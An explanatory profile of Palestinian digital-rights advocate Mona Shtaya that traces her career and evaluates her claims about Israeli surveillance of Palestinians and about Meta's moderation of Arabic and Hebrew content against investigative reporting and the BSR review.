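# Mona Shtaya: Palestinian digital-rights advocate

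## Who is Mona Shtaya, and how did she come to work on digital rights?

Mona Shtaya (منى شتيه) is a Palestinian campaigner and writer on digital rights in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA). She focuses on the surveillance of Palestinians and on how social media companies treat posts about Palestine. She has written about both for policy institutes in Washington, and journalists and human rights groups interview her about them. According to a February 2025 notice from the Migration and Technology Monitor, a group that studies border technology, she also appears in *The Palestine Laboratory*, Antony Loewenstein's Al Jazeera documentary, which argues that Israel tests technology on Palestinians and then exports it.

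People cite Shtaya partly because she lives under the systems she describes. In late 2021 she told a podcast from Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, that surveillance was affecting how she communicated with her close family. In October 2024, on *All about Digital Rights with Mona Shtaya*, a podcast episode from Front Line Defenders, which supports human rights defenders at risk, she described a constant fear of spyware on her devices and threats over her work. She can describe being watched from experience, but she relies like anyone else on investigations and company disclosures to know how a particular system works or how often a company removes a certain kind of post. She is also an advocate with a side in the dispute.

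### Digital rights and content moderation

Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and free expression, as they apply online and to digital technology. *Know Your Digital Rights*, a guide for Palestinians from 7amleh, an organisation Shtaya worked for, lists internet access first, followed by freedom of expression and information and the right to peaceful assembly. Shtaya told Front Line Defenders that digital rights extend human rights into online spaces, crediting the definition to the United Nations. She added that nobody can separate the online from the offline, because harm in one can lead to harm in the other. When violence breaks out somewhere, people there film it and post the footage while others post incitement against them, and the incitement can end in physical attacks on people for who they are.

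In the same interview, she listed problems in the region that broadly reflect what her work covers. She said that legislation lags behind technology, and that governments mostly use new laws against political opponents, journalists and human rights defenders. She cited Tunisia, where the authorities have arrested activists and civil society workers under Decree 54. She blamed much of the harm on vague wording, since a ban on "disinformation" can cover ordinary news that criticises a government. She also complained that outsiders cannot tell what officials ask platforms to delete or what information the two exchange, and that platforms silence some voices far more than others.

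Some of Shtaya's work applies well beyond Palestine. One of her two sessions at a regional digital-rights conference in November 2022 dealt with the censorship of Arabic material on sexual and reproductive health, according to her speaker page, Bread&Net's *Mona Shtaya l منى شتيه*.

Her other session was about content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or leave up what users post. The panel discussed the Oversight Board, a group of independent experts who review difficult moderation decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Board began accepting cases in October 2020. Bread&Net described the questions the Board faces as "what to take down, what to leave up, and why".

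In a 2022 interview, Shtaya described one such decision. Facebook took down the page of AlQastal, a Jerusalem news outlet, during a month of escalating violence. 7amleh reported the removal, and Facebook later restored the page. The Palestinian news site Palestine Chronicle summarised the interview in *‘As Palestinians, We Cannot Escape Israel’s Surveillance’*.

### Campaign groups and policy institutes

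Four organisations recur in her biographies. She was employed by two campaign groups, 7amleh and Digital Action, and held non-resident positions at two policy institutes, the Middle East Institute (MEI) and the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy (TIMEP). A person can hold a non-resident position alongside a job elsewhere.

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, takes its name from the Arabic word for "campaign"; people who type Arabic in Latin letters use 7 for one of the word's consonants. The group dates from 2013, according to *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (2026), an article from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation. 7amleh documents violations of Palestinians' digital rights, trains people in digital security and presses companies to change their practices. In its report on the first half of 2026, 7amleh (2026) listed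 changes it had secured to Microsoft's Bing Maps, a digital security conference in Bethlehem with about 200 participants, and appearances at the annual meetings of Meta and PayPal.

Digital Action works globally and describes its purpose as building coalitions to hold large technology companies to account and to protect democracy and human rights from digital threats. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Global Coalition for Tech Justice* (2023) lists Digital Action as the coalition's parent. The coalition wants these companies to protect elections and users' rights everywhere, especially in the poorer countries it accuses them of neglecting.

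MEI publishes analysis of the region's politics and security. TIMEP supports advocates, scholars and analysts who live in the region or have close ties to it, and its fellows write policy analysis on an assigned theme or country. According to the call for applications for Shtaya's year, reproduced on the listings site fundsforNGOs, fellows would receive a stipend but would not be full-time staff.

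### From anti-corruption outreach to 7amleh

Shtaya started out in communications. She worked at Transparency Palestine, the national chapter of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, where she handled community outreach and social media. None of her biographies dates the job. BuildPalestine's *Mona Shtaya*, a speaker profile for a 2021 summit, adds that she had done communications and campaign work for several civil society organisations.

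The earliest firm date is 2017, when she joined 7amleh's advisory board, according to BuildPalestine. Advisory board members can usually hold another job, so she may have been advising a digital-rights organisation while she still worked on corruption. It is impossible to tell because her years at Transparency Palestine are undated. It is also unclear when she moved from the board to a working post, but by 2021 she was 7amleh's local advocacy manager, and by the end of that year Al-Shabaka was introducing her as its advocacy advisor.

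She does not seem to have explained why she changed fields, at least in the obvious sources. The biographies list her posts without giving reasons for the change. When the Front Line Defenders host opened by asking about herself and her work, she gave her field, her nationality and her focus on censorship and surveillance, and the conversation moved on to what a digital rights defender does.

Shtaya's anti-corruption work and her digital-rights work both involve pressing for disclosure. An anti-corruption group tries to make officials disclose what they do with public money and power. Part of Shtaya's complaint about governments and platforms is that neither tells the public enough about what governments request and what platforms grant. Front Line Defenders' profile, *Mona Shtaya*, describes both periods together as more than a decade in non-profit organisations, working for transparency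 and holding "governments and big tech accountable". This overlap makes her move look less abrupt, but it doesn't explain why she made it.

Shtaya studied for an MA in Social Media and Digital Communication at the University of Westminster while she was 7amleh's advocacy advisor and an MEI scholar, according to *Mona Shtaya*, her author page at the London-based news site The New Arab. She had finished the degree by November 2022. Her known training is in communications, and her biographies don't mention law or computer science. This fits her work, which is mostly explaining technical systems to the public and organising pressure on companies.

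### MEI, Digital Action and two fellowships

Shtaya held her position at MEI by spring 2022. The institute published her essay on Israeli surveillance, *Nowhere to hide* (Shtaya, 2022), on 27 April, and at about the same time interviewers began to introduce her as an MEI scholar as well as 7amleh's advisor. She was first part of the institute's programme on cyber security and emerging technology, and by November 2022 she was also part of its Palestine–Israel programme.

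She left 7amleh for Digital Action between November 2022 and May 2023. The November 2022 conference page lists her at 7amleh. When TIMEP (2023) announced its new fellows on 22 May 2023, it described her as Digital Action's campaigns and partnerships manager for MENA and its corporate engagement lead, and referred to her work at 7amleh in the past tense.

That announcement shows that Shtaya was working at Digital Action by May 2023. She still had that job when MEI published her essay about Meta's platforms on 13 November 2023, along with a one-year fellowship at TIMEP and a scholar's affiliation at MEI. The essay's byline named her as a TIMEP fellow, so a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that she had gone there straight from 7amleh.

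Under the terms of the call, the TIMEP fellowship ran for 12 months from mid-May 2023, so it was due to end in mid-May 2024. Shtaya was one of eleven fellows that year, and her assigned theme was surveillance, privacy and digital rights across MENA. TIMEP has not published the exact day she finished. Consistent with that schedule, her biography in Pearls and Irritations' *Mona Shtaya* (2024), an author page at an Australian public affairs journal, no longer mentioned the fellowship by 19 September 2024.

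The same biography now also lists a 2024 fellowship at the Migration and Technology Monitor. The Refugee Law Lab, a Canadian research group, set up the Monitor with several partners as an archive of work on migration and technology. Its founders wanted to hear from the people on whom governments test border technology, because they thought researchers and officials routinely left out those people's views. The fellowship has the same aim. Shtaya's cohort chose its successors, reading 510 applications and interviewing ten finalists, according to the Monitor.

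In April 2025, the Migration and Technology Monitor published an interview with her about life in the West Bank under Israeli surveillance. It called her a "2024/25" fellow, so her fellowship may have continued into 2025. The Turkish news site bianet translated the interview within days.

### Where the biographies conflict

The sources contradict each other most plainly on her TIMEP fellowship. The Middle East Institute's author page, *Mona Shtaya*, still lists the fellowship as current, while TIMEP's *Mona Shtaya* calls her a former fellow. TIMEP is the better authority on its own fellowship, and the 2024 biographies agree with it. The MEI text seems to date from her fellowship year and not to have been revised since, and the most recent article on the page is from November 2023.

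An out-of-date page is also poor evidence that Shtaya still holds her position at the Middle East Institute (MEI). The institute's page is headed "Non-Resident Scholar" but also has a notice describing her as a guest contributor. In September 2024, Pearls and Irritations listed her MEI affiliation as current, but only with the Palestine–Israel programme. Front Line Defenders describes her role in the cyber security programme as a past one, and she seems to have left that programme between May 2023 and September 2024. The Palestine Chronicle once called her a "resident" scholar, almost certainly by mistake.

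Her titles at 7amleh are harder to sort out. A BuildPalestine profile calls her "Advocacy Consultant" in the heading and "Local Advocacy Manager" in the text. Sources from late 2021 to November 2022 then consistently use "Advocacy Advisor". Later biographies from TIMEP and MEI both call her 7amleh's former "Advocacy and Communications Manager". She could have taken on that role in her last months there, after the November conference, or the biographies may be combining several roles under one title. The sources don't show which explanation is right, but the difference hardly affects an account of her work because all the titles describe advocacy.

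Biographies differ even less about her other jobs. At Transparency Palestine she is an outreach "coordinator" in one biography and an outreach "specialist" in others, some of which also list a second post in social media or digital communication. At Digital Action she is nearly always "Manager", but one undated staff listing has "Director", perhaps after a promotion. Two biographies misspell the organisation's name as "Digital Actions".

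### Her position in 2026

The most recent dated evidence of Shtaya's work at Digital Action is a brief it released in October 2025 on technology companies and online disinformation in the region's conflicts. She wrote it in collaboration with two partner organisations, Beam Reports and Kashif. Digital Action was still posting on social media on 13 November 2025. There is no announcement that she has left or that the organisation has closed, but it is unclear what post she holds in 2026 or whether Digital Action is still operating.

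## What does she argue about the surveillance of Palestinians?

Shtaya's fullest statement of her views is "Nowhere to hide", an essay she published with the Middle East Institute in April 2022. She argues that Israel watches Palestinians both to gather information and to make them feel watched, and she suspects that the second aim does more harm. The Israeli military describes its surveillance systems as counter-terrorism. Most of her account of how the systems work holds up, and reporting from 2025 has strengthened a part that had only one source when she wrote. A few of her claims go further than her evidence.

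### The argument of "Nowhere to hide"

Shtaya begins with the many forms of monitoring a Palestinian may face: street cameras in Hebron and East Jerusalem, face scans at checkpoints, spyware on activists' phones, and monitoring of calls and social media. Israel also controls the underlying telecommunications infrastructure. When she wrote, Palestinians in the West Bank had 3G mobile internet and those in Gaza had 2G, while Israel was moving to 5G. She argues that this makes Palestinians' internet access more expensive and their communications less secure.

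As well as blaming Israel, she accuses the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, of invading people's privacy to monitor them and silence opponents. She also criticises social media companies for collecting personal data for profit, which the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls "surveillance capitalism", and says Palestinians are especially exposed because no law protects their privacy. She makes both criticisms briefly and cites no cases. However, Arouri (2026) supports her point about the law in *Surveillance Without Oversight*, which described cameras spreading across the West Bank in a legal vacuum. The authorities acknowledged that a draft law had existed since 2021, but its contents remained secret.

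Shtaya uses the panopticon to explain what monitoring does to people. In this prison, proposed by the 18th-century English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a guard in a central tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't tell when he is looking, so they behave as if he always is. The French philosopher Michel Foucault concluded that surveillance can have a permanent effect even if it is intermittent. Shtaya thinks Israeli cameras work this way. She compares them to the army's practice of "demonstrating presence", in which soldiers patrol Palestinian communities to be seen.

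She argues that people who feel watched keep their opinions to themselves, avoid political organising and lose trust in one another. She adds that Israel profits by testing surveillance tools on Palestinians and selling the tools to repressive governments. She proposes an international campaign to make governments cut ties with the suppliers until the suppliers comply with international law.

The panopticon comparison fits some of these tools better than others. A street camera can frighten people because they can see it. Spyware works best when its targets don't suspect it, and then they have no reason to change their behavior. Spyware can produce the effect Shtaya describes only once people hear about it, often from journalists and campaigners trying to stop it.

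### How Blue Wolf works

Shtaya's most detailed example is Blue Wolf, an Israeli military phone app that matches photographs of Palestinians to a database of profiles. The Washington Post was the first to publicly describe how the app works, in an investigation republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). The Post interviewed two former soldiers and drew on accounts that they and four others had given Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans who oppose the occupation.

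A soldier stops someone and photographs their face with an army phone. In Breaking the Silence's *The military wants to enter the people into its system for control*, one sergeant said he also entered the person's identity number and photographed the card. The app then looks for a matching profile. If it finds one, the screen flashes red for immediate arrest, yellow for detention or green to let the person pass. Five soldiers described the colours, and the Post obtained a screenshot. If the person is not yet in the system, the photograph creates a new entry.

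The profiles come from a smaller version of Wolf Pack, a database of photographs, family histories, education and security ratings for virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank. Before Blue Wolf put this information on their phones, soldiers had to call an operations room to have someone look a person up in Wolf Pack. According to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), Palestinians often waited a very long time for the answer.

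Shtaya's figure of at least 50 Palestinians per shift comes from an article in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which The Forward republished as *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names*. Commanders told soldiers that anyone who missed the quota would have to stay on duty. A group of combat soldiers protested, and the commanders repeated the order. Shtaya presents the quota as a general rule, but other soldiers described different targets. The sergeant in Hebron had to collect ten faces on an outing, and another soldier said his unit had to take at least 1,500 photographs a week. Units also competed for prizes such as a night off.

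She also wrongly dates the initiative to 2020 and suggests that Israel developed it while the world was busy with the pandemic. Haaretz reported that the army had used Blue Wolf for two and a half years, which puts its start in 2019, before the pandemic.

The military told the Post that its "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life. It refused to discuss its capabilities and gave Haaretz a similar answer. *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank*, an article in the newspaper Israel Hayom (Levy, 2021), likewise described technology designed to flag terrorist activity in real time.

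The quality-of-life argument has some merit, since a quick answer from an app can spare someone a long wait at the roadside, but it doesn't explain the quotas. Soldiers had to photograph people at random, including people the army had no intelligence on, and one told Haaretz that the task came at the expense of protecting the public. This supports Shtaya's view that Blue Wolf is a tool of mass monitoring. She doesn't discuss whether the app has ever helped to prevent an attack, and the soldiers' accounts don't settle that question.

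Amnesty International later did its own fieldwork in Hebron and described a related system, Red Wolf, which scans faces at checkpoints and can add people to a database without their consent. Israeli forces had not officially confirmed using facial recognition, but Amnesty considered the soldiers' testimony and an army instructional video ample evidence that Blue Wolf used it.

Amnesty cites Shtaya's essay for its statement that Wolf Pack is meant to hold a profile of every Palestinian in the West Bank, so it doesn't independently confirm her account on this point. An article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct on human rights, then credits the claim to Amnesty. A reader could easily mistake these for three independent sources.

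### The Jerusalem cameras and the Supreme Court

Citing Jerusalem's municipality, Shtaya writes that it has 1,000 cameras able to identify objects, 10% of them connected to servers that can analyse the data. Amnesty International's *Surveillance stifles activism* traces the numbers to 2020 and confirms that 100 cameras had such a connection. But the municipality said that only some of the cameras could recognise objects, and that the cameras were for managing public space and transport. Object recognition is also different from facial recognition.

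Mabat 2000, the police system in the Old City, is a stronger example for her argument. Amnesty reports that the authorities began upgrading it in 2017 so that it could recognise faces and track people on a watchlist. By March 2022, around 400 cameras were sending live pictures to a police control centre.

Shtaya also accuses Israel of a double standard on privacy. She writes that Israel's Supreme Court struck down a proposal for facial-recognition cameras in Israeli public spaces, "presumably because Jewish citizens of Israel would have been affected". She may well be mistaken about the ruling. Five months earlier, the Post article in Stars and Stripes described substantial opposition to the proposal, including from the government's own privacy agency, but mentioned no court ruling. It would also be unusual for a court to strike down a mere proposal.

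Israeli officials were arguing over whether to allow such cameras in Israel while, according to a former soldier and four residents, the army was already scanning faces in Hebron without telling the people who lived there. That double standard doesn't depend on a court ruling, but Shtaya's guess about the judges' motives does, so the guess shouldn't be repeated unless someone can identify the judgment.

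### Does surveillance make people censor themselves?

Breaking the Silence, a group of former soldiers, gives some support to Shtaya's claim about intent. It told Amnesty International that the army used Blue Wolf in Hebron partly to demonstrate its presence, and one of its researchers said the city's cameras let Palestinians know that someone is always watching them.

Individual accounts show that surveillance can deeply affect a household, but not how many households it affects. In her essay, Shtaya writes that some women in Jerusalem are afraid to remove their hijabs at home. When Al-Shabaka interviewed her in late 2021, she attributed the story to one East Jerusalem woman, who said she even slept in hers. Her testimony came from research by 7amleh, Shtaya's employer at the time. 7amleh's *Intensification of Surveillance in East Jerusalem and Impact on Palestinian Residents’ Rights* (2021)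 reports interviews with 30 residents. In Hebron, a father of four told the Post that he no longer let his children play in front of the house, and that relatives avoided visiting.

Shtaya cites a study of Wikipedia as broader evidence of a chilling effect, in which people say or search for less because they believe they are being watched. She doesn't name the study, but her description fits Jonathon Penney's "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use" (2016). Penney compared monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the United States. Views had been rising, but they fell abruptly that month and then trended downward.

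The timing suggests that news of surveillance put people off reading about these subjects, but page views can't show why any particular reader stayed away. Palestinians under military occupation have more to fear than most Wikipedia readers, so the effect on them could be larger, but Penney didn't measure it.

The closest thing to a direct test is a WhatsApp survey of 502 Palestinian Jerusalemites, conducted in September and October 2024 and reported in 7amleh's *Intensification of Surveillance in East Jerusalem Since October 2023* (2024). About 65% said surveillance affected their freedom of expression on social media or messaging platforms, and 41% said they censored what they posted. Yet 63% were not at all concerned about monitoring on social media, and 77% had never deleted or hidden content because of privacy worries. This suggests that many people censor themselves, but not that everyone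 lives in constant fear.

The survey can't isolate the effect of surveillance, because police were also arresting people over their posts. 7amleh counted 109 indictments of Jerusalemites for incitement to terrorism as of May 2024. Its earlier research found that many people kept posting in 2021 despite their fears, because international support and a mass movement in the city encouraged them. Fear of being watched doesn't always produce the obedience that the panopticon implies. The WhatsApp format may also have skewed the results, since people very worried about monitoring had good reason not to answer.

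### Phone interception

Shtaya states as fact that Israel can monitor every phone conversation in the West Bank and Gaza, and that every mobile device imported into Gaza through the Kerem Shalom crossing contains an Israeli bug. Both claims come from one anonymous former member of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. Masarwa interviewed him for *Israel can monitor every telephone call in West Bank and Gaza*, an article on the news site Middle East Eye.

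He said that hundreds of soldiers were listening at any given time, and that the domestic security service, Shin Bet, used private information to press people into informing on others. The agency might threaten to expose a gay man or an unfaithful husband, or offer to pay someone's debts. If he was right, Palestinians have a practical reason to distrust one another, as Shtaya says they do.

One anonymous source was weak support for such large claims, but the claim about phone calls now has much better evidence. In August 2025, The Guardian reported, in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' mobile calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Israel had long intercepted calls through its control of the telecommunications infrastructure, but the new system let officers replay them later. The unit kept the calls for about a month, according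 to SAN's *‘A million calls an hour’*, so it could listen to old conversations of people who only later attracted its interest. Some people in the unit said their colleagues had used the material to blackmail people or justify detaining them.

Microsoft initially said a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people. After telling Israeli officials that storing the surveillance data had broken its terms, it ended the unit's access to some services in September 2025 (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, 2025).

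The same three news organisations found that Unit 8200 had also used intercepted calls and text messages to train a language model to understand spoken Arabic. A military spokesperson declined to discuss the model but said the army used various intelligence methods to thwart terrorism, according to an extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

Shtaya was therefore largely right about the interception of calls. The claim about bugged handsets still seems to rest on the original source. Israel also wouldn't need to bug every phone to record calls, because it could intercept them on the network.

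### Are Palestinians a testing ground?

Shtaya's main example of a tool that Israel used on Palestinians and also sold abroad is Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. It can copy a phone's messages, passwords and location, and record through its microphone and camera. Newer versions can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. In November 2021, investigators revealed that hackers had used Pegasus on six Palestinian human rights defenders. The six came from organisations that Israel had recently designated as terrorist, according to The Palestine Chronicle. Shtaya discusses these cases alongside the use of Pegasus against critics of the governments of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Morocco.

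Her examples don't show that Israel tested Pegasus on Palestinians before selling it. She told Al-Shabaka that the surveillance of two of the six had begun in 2020. In the same interview she listed Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist murdered in 2018, among the foreign targets, although the published forensic evidence concerns the phones of people close to him. Either way, his case came before those two. Israel may have used Pegasus on Palestinians earlier, but the known cases don't show that it did.

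The claim is stronger for cameras and biometric systems, which identify people by physical features such as the face. Amnesty International dates Israeli trials of biometric identification on Palestinians to 1999. Who Profits, a research centre that studies companies involved in the occupation, found that firms used Jerusalem's Old City and its Palestinian residents both to test surveillance products and to market them. Shtaya's essay doesn't follow a particular product from its trial on Palestinians to its sale abroad, which would be necessary to prove the whole sequence.

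### Project Nimbus and her later work

Five months after "Nowhere to hide", Shtaya (2022) applied her argument to American companies in *Project Nimbus*, an article for The New Arab. Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud storage and artificial intelligence to the Israeli government. Shtaya predicted that it would strengthen surveillance of Palestinians. She also accused Google of forcing out Ariel Koren, an employee who had opposed the contract, and urged other staff to speak up because they know the technology from the inside.

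She had no evidence that Israel was using Nimbus for surveillance, so she was forecasting from what the contract offered and from Israel's record. The 2025 investigations confirmed her general worry about commercial cloud services, but the case involved Microsoft. As for the treatment of employees, Fortune (2024) reported that Google fired 28 workers after a sit-in against Nimbus. Police had arrested nine of them, so Google could argue that it was punishing disruption rather than opinions.

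By September 2024, Shtaya was also linking surveillance to the bombing of Gaza. In an interview for Palestine Deep Dive's *EXPOSED* (2024), she said Israel's automated targeting systems had led to attacks on civilians in their homes "for the sake of being Palestinians". Three Unit 8200 sources later told The Guardian that the stored phone data had helped the military prepare deadly airstrikes. Their accounts support a link between mass surveillance and the strikes, but don't show that the military targeted people simply because they were Palestinian.

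In a 2025 interview with the Migration and Technology Monitor, Shtaya again discussed daily life in the West Bank, where checkpoints can work like borders inside a city. A Hebron resident told Amnesty International that soldiers could stop people on their way home by telling them their names were not in the database.

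## What does she argue about social media companies, and does the evidence support it?

Shtaya argues that social media companies take down too much of what Palestinians post in Arabic and leave up too much incitement against them in Hebrew. While working at 7amleh, she told SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights organisation, that these were the two aims of a single campaign against Palestinians. By 2023 she was also arguing that the companies protect people in rich countries better. A review that Meta commissioned supports most of her first two claims, at least for May 2021, but the reviewers found no sign that Meta meant to discriminate. The evidence for her claim about rich countries is thinner.

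### Her case in three articles

She set out the first two claims in *Narratives and Social Media*, an article TIMEP published on 18 June 2021, two years before her fellowship there. That May, Palestinians had used social media to document protests over evictions in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of Jerusalem, and many found their posts deleted or their accounts suspended. Instagram and Twitter apologised and blamed technical faults. Shtaya replied that the complaints had continued after the apologies.

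Her best evidence of Meta's mistakes came from 7amleh's appeals. The organisation had appealed 250 cases to Instagram and 175 to Facebook, and each platform had restored about 20% of them, or roughly 85 in total. These reversals prove that Meta made mistakes, but not how often, because hundreds of other cases were still waiting for an answer. Shtaya also warned that automated systems would learn from wrongful removals and repeat them.

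She added the comparison with rich countries in *Tainted Narratives*, which TIMEP published on 24 October 2023. Her MEI essay, *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (2023), followed three weeks later. It focuses on Meta and contains her most concrete example.

### A lower threshold for Palestinian comments

Instagram screens comments with a hostile-speech classifier, software that estimates how likely a comment is to be hateful or violent. Meta hides comments that score above a threshold, which was usually 80%. Shtaya writes that after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories alone.

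Suppose three comments score 30%, 50% and 90%. At the usual threshold, Instagram hides only the third. At 40% it also hides the second, and at 25% it hides all three. If the scores are accurate, about seven in ten comments that score 30% are harmless, so a threshold of 25% hides many harmless comments to catch a smaller number of hostile ones. Shtaya says the change significantly stifled Palestinian expression. Her inference is reasonable, though she has no count of the comments affected.

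The figures come from *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on internal documents. Muslim employees had objected to the second change, and one wrote that Meta's words and actions seemed "completely opposed". In Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold further there to get the same results as elsewhere.

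Meta was therefore trying to leave a similar amount of hostile content visible in each place, so it treated comments with identical scores differently depending on where they came from. That is defensible if the classifier works equally well everywhere, but reviewers had told Meta a year earlier that it was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. It is unclear how Meta counted violations, but if it used the same classifier, the errors would have made Palestinian comments look worse than they were.

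Meta also lowered the thresholds for removing posts. The Oversight Board noted that the changes were meant to be temporary but that Meta had not reversed them by 11 December 2023. According to The Forward, the Board reviewed two videos that automated systems had removed because of the lower thresholds. One appeared to show the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, and the other a woman being kidnapped by Hamas. The lower thresholds could also suppress evidence of violence against Israelis.

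### What the BSR review found

In 2021 the Oversight Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy on responsible business, to do it (Meta, 2022). BSR carried out human rights due diligence, which assesses how a company's policies and conduct affect human rights. It interviewed Meta staff and affected people, examined individual cases and saw internal data that outsiders can't get. The review covered only May 2021.

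BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, even after adjusting for the number of speakers. It also found that Meta missed more violations in Hebrew, and that Meta's conduct appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and right to equal treatment.

Several of the causes were mundane. Meta had an Arabic hostile-speech classifier but no Hebrew one, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff just before the crisis. It may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A contractor working from an American list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Instagram then hid search results for the hashtag, which people were using to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

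Another cause was Meta's policy on "dangerous organisations and individuals", which restricts praise of groups such as Hamas and carries steep penalties. Meta based it partly on American counter-terrorism law. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break this rule while discussing ordinary politics.

BSR found no evidence that Meta or its employees set out to harm any group. It called the bias unintentional, meaning that neutral-looking policies had unequal effects. Rights groups questioned this distinction in a joint statement published by IFEX, a free-expression network. "Unintentional" fits May 2021 better than October 2023, because Meta had read BSR's findings by then.

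Shtaya is right that the review confirmed bias, but she rarely mentions what it found about intent. In her MEI essay she says platforms suppress Palestinian views "deliberately or not", which fits BSR's conclusion. She was less careful with Front Line Defenders, describing "systematic efforts" by the Israeli government and the platforms to silence people.

BSR also couldn't determine in its review how much moderation each language should have had, because Meta had no data on how often posts in each language broke its rules.

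### Too little moderation in Hebrew

BSR recommended that Meta continue working on a Hebrew classifier. Meta marked the recommendation "Complete" in September 2023 (Meta, 2023). But according to Shtaya's MEI essay, the company admitted internally after 7 October that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Schechner and colleagues also reported that some of Meta's tools lacked enough Hebrew data to work well.

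Meta had launched a classifier and defined "complete" to include partial implementation, so the label was accurate by its own definition. It would still have misled anyone who took it to mean that Hebrew comments on Instagram now got the same screening as Arabic ones. The gap also weakens the impression that Meta tightened its filters in Israel, because a 40% threshold can't catch hostile Hebrew comments if no Hebrew classifier is scoring them. Shtaya later told Front Line Defenders that the classifier was "basically not working", but her evidence only concerns Instagram comments.

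A Guardian article, *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, raised related problems. According to an extract from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta had no "policy precision" measure for its enforcement in Hebrew. Its rules also banned "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allowed "boycott Arab stores". Meta said it had several ways of checking accuracy in Hebrew, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

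It is harder to say how much incitement Meta missed. 7amleh reported more than 590,000 hateful or violent Hebrew posts in a late 2023 briefing, but its own language model had classified them and most were on X, so the figure is weak evidence about Meta. Shtaya also suggests that online incitement encouraged settlers to attack Palestinians in the West Bank. That is plausible, but she doesn't link any particular post to an attack.

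BSR also found that Meta had left up Arabic content that incited against Israelis or praised Hamas. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, detected 86% more antisemitic content in the 25 days after the October 7 attack than in the 25 days before, according to *Arabic and English Antisemitism on Social Media Platforms Post-October 7* (Andre'ev and Portnoy, 2024), a paper for the Israeli institute INSS. Meta was responding to a real problem when it tightened its filters. Shtaya acknowledges that online hatred also hurt Jewish communities, and cites the destruction of a historic synagogue in Tunisia.

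### Guns and "terrorists"

Two of Shtaya's examples involve content that Meta's software produced. When people asked WhatsApp's AI image generator for "Palestinian" or "Muslim boy Palestinian", it often drew guns or boys holding them. The prompt "Israeli boy" produced children playing football or reading, and even "Israel army" tended to produce smiling men in uniform without weapons.

In the other case, an Instagram user's profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". Instagram's automatic translation rendered it as "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." Meta apologised.

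These cases show software reproducing an ugly stereotype, but they don't show that Meta moderates posts unfairly, because the systems that generate images and translate text are different from those that remove content. Shtaya also doesn't say how many times people tried each image prompt, which matters because the same prompt can produce different images.

### The word "shaheed"

The Arabic word *shaheed* usually translates as "martyr". Meta treated it as praise whenever someone used it for a person on the company's list of dangerous individuals. But Palestinians also use the word to mourn the dead, including civilians.

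Shtaya told Front Line Defenders that for years Meta had denied censoring the word "shaheed". In 2023, when Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice, it disclosed that the word led to more removals than any other on its platforms. The Board concluded in March 2024 that Meta's policy on the word was too broad. Fortune reported that July that Meta had changed the policy. Meta now allows the word unless the post otherwise praises violence or breaks another rule.

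This is the clearest case of Meta conceding a point Shtaya had long made. The effect of the change is harder to measure. In *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, a study for Shtaya's former employer 7amleh, Cristiano (2026) reported that complaints involving the word fell significantly after July 2024. But he found only 17 such complaints in five years, too few to establish much of a trend.

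### Requests from Israel's Cyber Unit

Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the justice ministry, asks platforms to remove content voluntarily under their own rules, without a court order. Shtaya told Front Line Defenders that platforms had accepted 87% to 90% of these requests in 2019 and 94% by mid-November 2023. She attributed both figures to the Israeli authorities and said the unit had reported "hundreds of thousands" of posts to platforms.

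The 2019 rate matches her 2021 article, in which the head of the unit said that companies granted nine in ten requests. But the same article has much lower figures for the first ten days of May 2021:

| Platform | Items Israel asked it to remove | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 598 | 46% |
| TikTok | 258 | 89% |
| Instagram | 246 | 41% |

Together that is about 55%. Some requests may still have been pending, but the figures show that companies, particularly Meta, didn't always grant 90% of Israel's requests.

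The 94% figure now has better support. Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign to Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* (2025) cited internal company data showing that Meta had complied with 94% of Israel's requests since 7 October 2023. Unlike the Cyber Unit, Meta had no reason to exaggerate the unit's success.

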